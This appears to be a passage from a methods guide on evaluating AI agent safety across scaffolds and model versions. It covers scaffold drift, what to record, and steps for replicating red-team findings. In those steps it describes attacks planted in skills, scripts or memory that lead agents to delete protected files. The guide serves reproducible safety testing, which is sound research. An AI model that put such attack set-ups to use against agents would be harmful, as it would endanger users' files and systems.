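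But the same scaffold can work better with one model than with another. *AgentSPEX* (2026) reports that two coding scaffolds scored lower after switching from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, Mini-SWE-agent by 1.2 points and Live-SWE-agent by 6.8. A frozen scaffold can thus make a newer model look worse, although the drop was smaller for Mini-SWE-agent, the simpler of the two. Ben Sghaier and colleagues add that some companies reportedly train their models for use with particular scaffolds. Such a model may behave less typically in an academic scaffold.

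Testing products directly avoids this mismatch and covers protections that no academic scaffold has. It is also the only way to find faults in the products themselves. However, each result describes only the version tested that month.

The frozen scaffold is better for testing whether models are becoming safer, but measuring the risk to users requires testing the product itself. A group that has the resources for both should run them on the same cases in the same week, because the difference in results shows how far the frozen scaffold has diverged from what people use.

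### What a paper should record

- The exact version of the scaffold and the date of every run, with automatic updates turned off. Jin and colleagues used Codex 0.124.0 and Claude Code 2.1.121. By the time of *Step-Zero Attack*, these had become 0.163.0 and 2.1.309.
- The model's full dated name, its reasoning effort, and any program that translated between it and the scaffold.
- The complete text of every request to the model, including the system prompt and tool descriptions.
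- The list of tools, with a note on whether the researchers disabled any by a setting or only by an instruction.
- The agent's permissions, including its access to files and the network, and who or what approved its actions.
- The limits on time, tokens, cost and model calls, and the number of runs that reached each limit.
- The random seeds, where the provider allows them, and the number of repeats. Seeds cannot replace repeats. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) drew on 60,000 trajectories and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even at the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible.
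- Every trajectory and the final state of the environment. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, also asks for tool inputs and outputs, environment versions, retries and any human intervention.

### Repeating a finding on a second scaffold and a current model

1. **Write down the cause and the expected result.** "The agent deletes protected files because the scaffold removed the warning" can be tested elsewhere. "The agent is unsafe in 40% of runs" cannot, because nobody knows what should stay the same.

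2. **Reproduce the original result first.** *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) separates three reasons why a repeated test may disagree with the record: the result varies between identical reruns, the machine is busier, or the software that grades the answers has changed. Rescoring the saved outputs several times, on a quiet machine and on a busy one, helps to tell these apart.

3. **Move the cases without rewriting them.** Li and colleagues wrote an adapter for each scaffold in AutoRedClaw. One part translates file locations, since OpenClaw keeps its memory file in the main folder and Nanobot in a subfolder. Another translates abilities, so that "read a file" becomes `read` in OpenClaw and `read_file` in Nanobot. The attack itself stays the same.

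4. **Check that each case still works.** The agent must come across the attack while doing the user's task, and the harmful outcome must not already exist at the start. The second scaffold must also support what the attack needs. In about a third of SkillSafetyBench's cases, the attack relies on working parts such as scripts or stored memory. When Jin and colleagues removed those parts from 20 such cases, successful attacks fell from an average of 11.3 to 1. A scaffold that lacks them would look safe for the same reason.

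5. **Run the old and the current model in both scaffolds.** Suppose the old model deletes protected files in 40% of runs in mini-SWE-agent and 20% in Claude Code, while the current model does so in 10% and 12%. Claude Code halved the old model's rate but gave the current model no clear benefit. A study with only the first and last of these figures would have found a drop from 40% to 12% and could not have explained it. If the old model is no longer available, an open-weight model can take its place in future comparisons, because its files do not change.

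6. **Repeat every combination and compare the results case by case.** Failed and blocked runs stay separate. If the interval is too wide to show whether the finding held, the paper should call the result inconclusive, not a failed replication.
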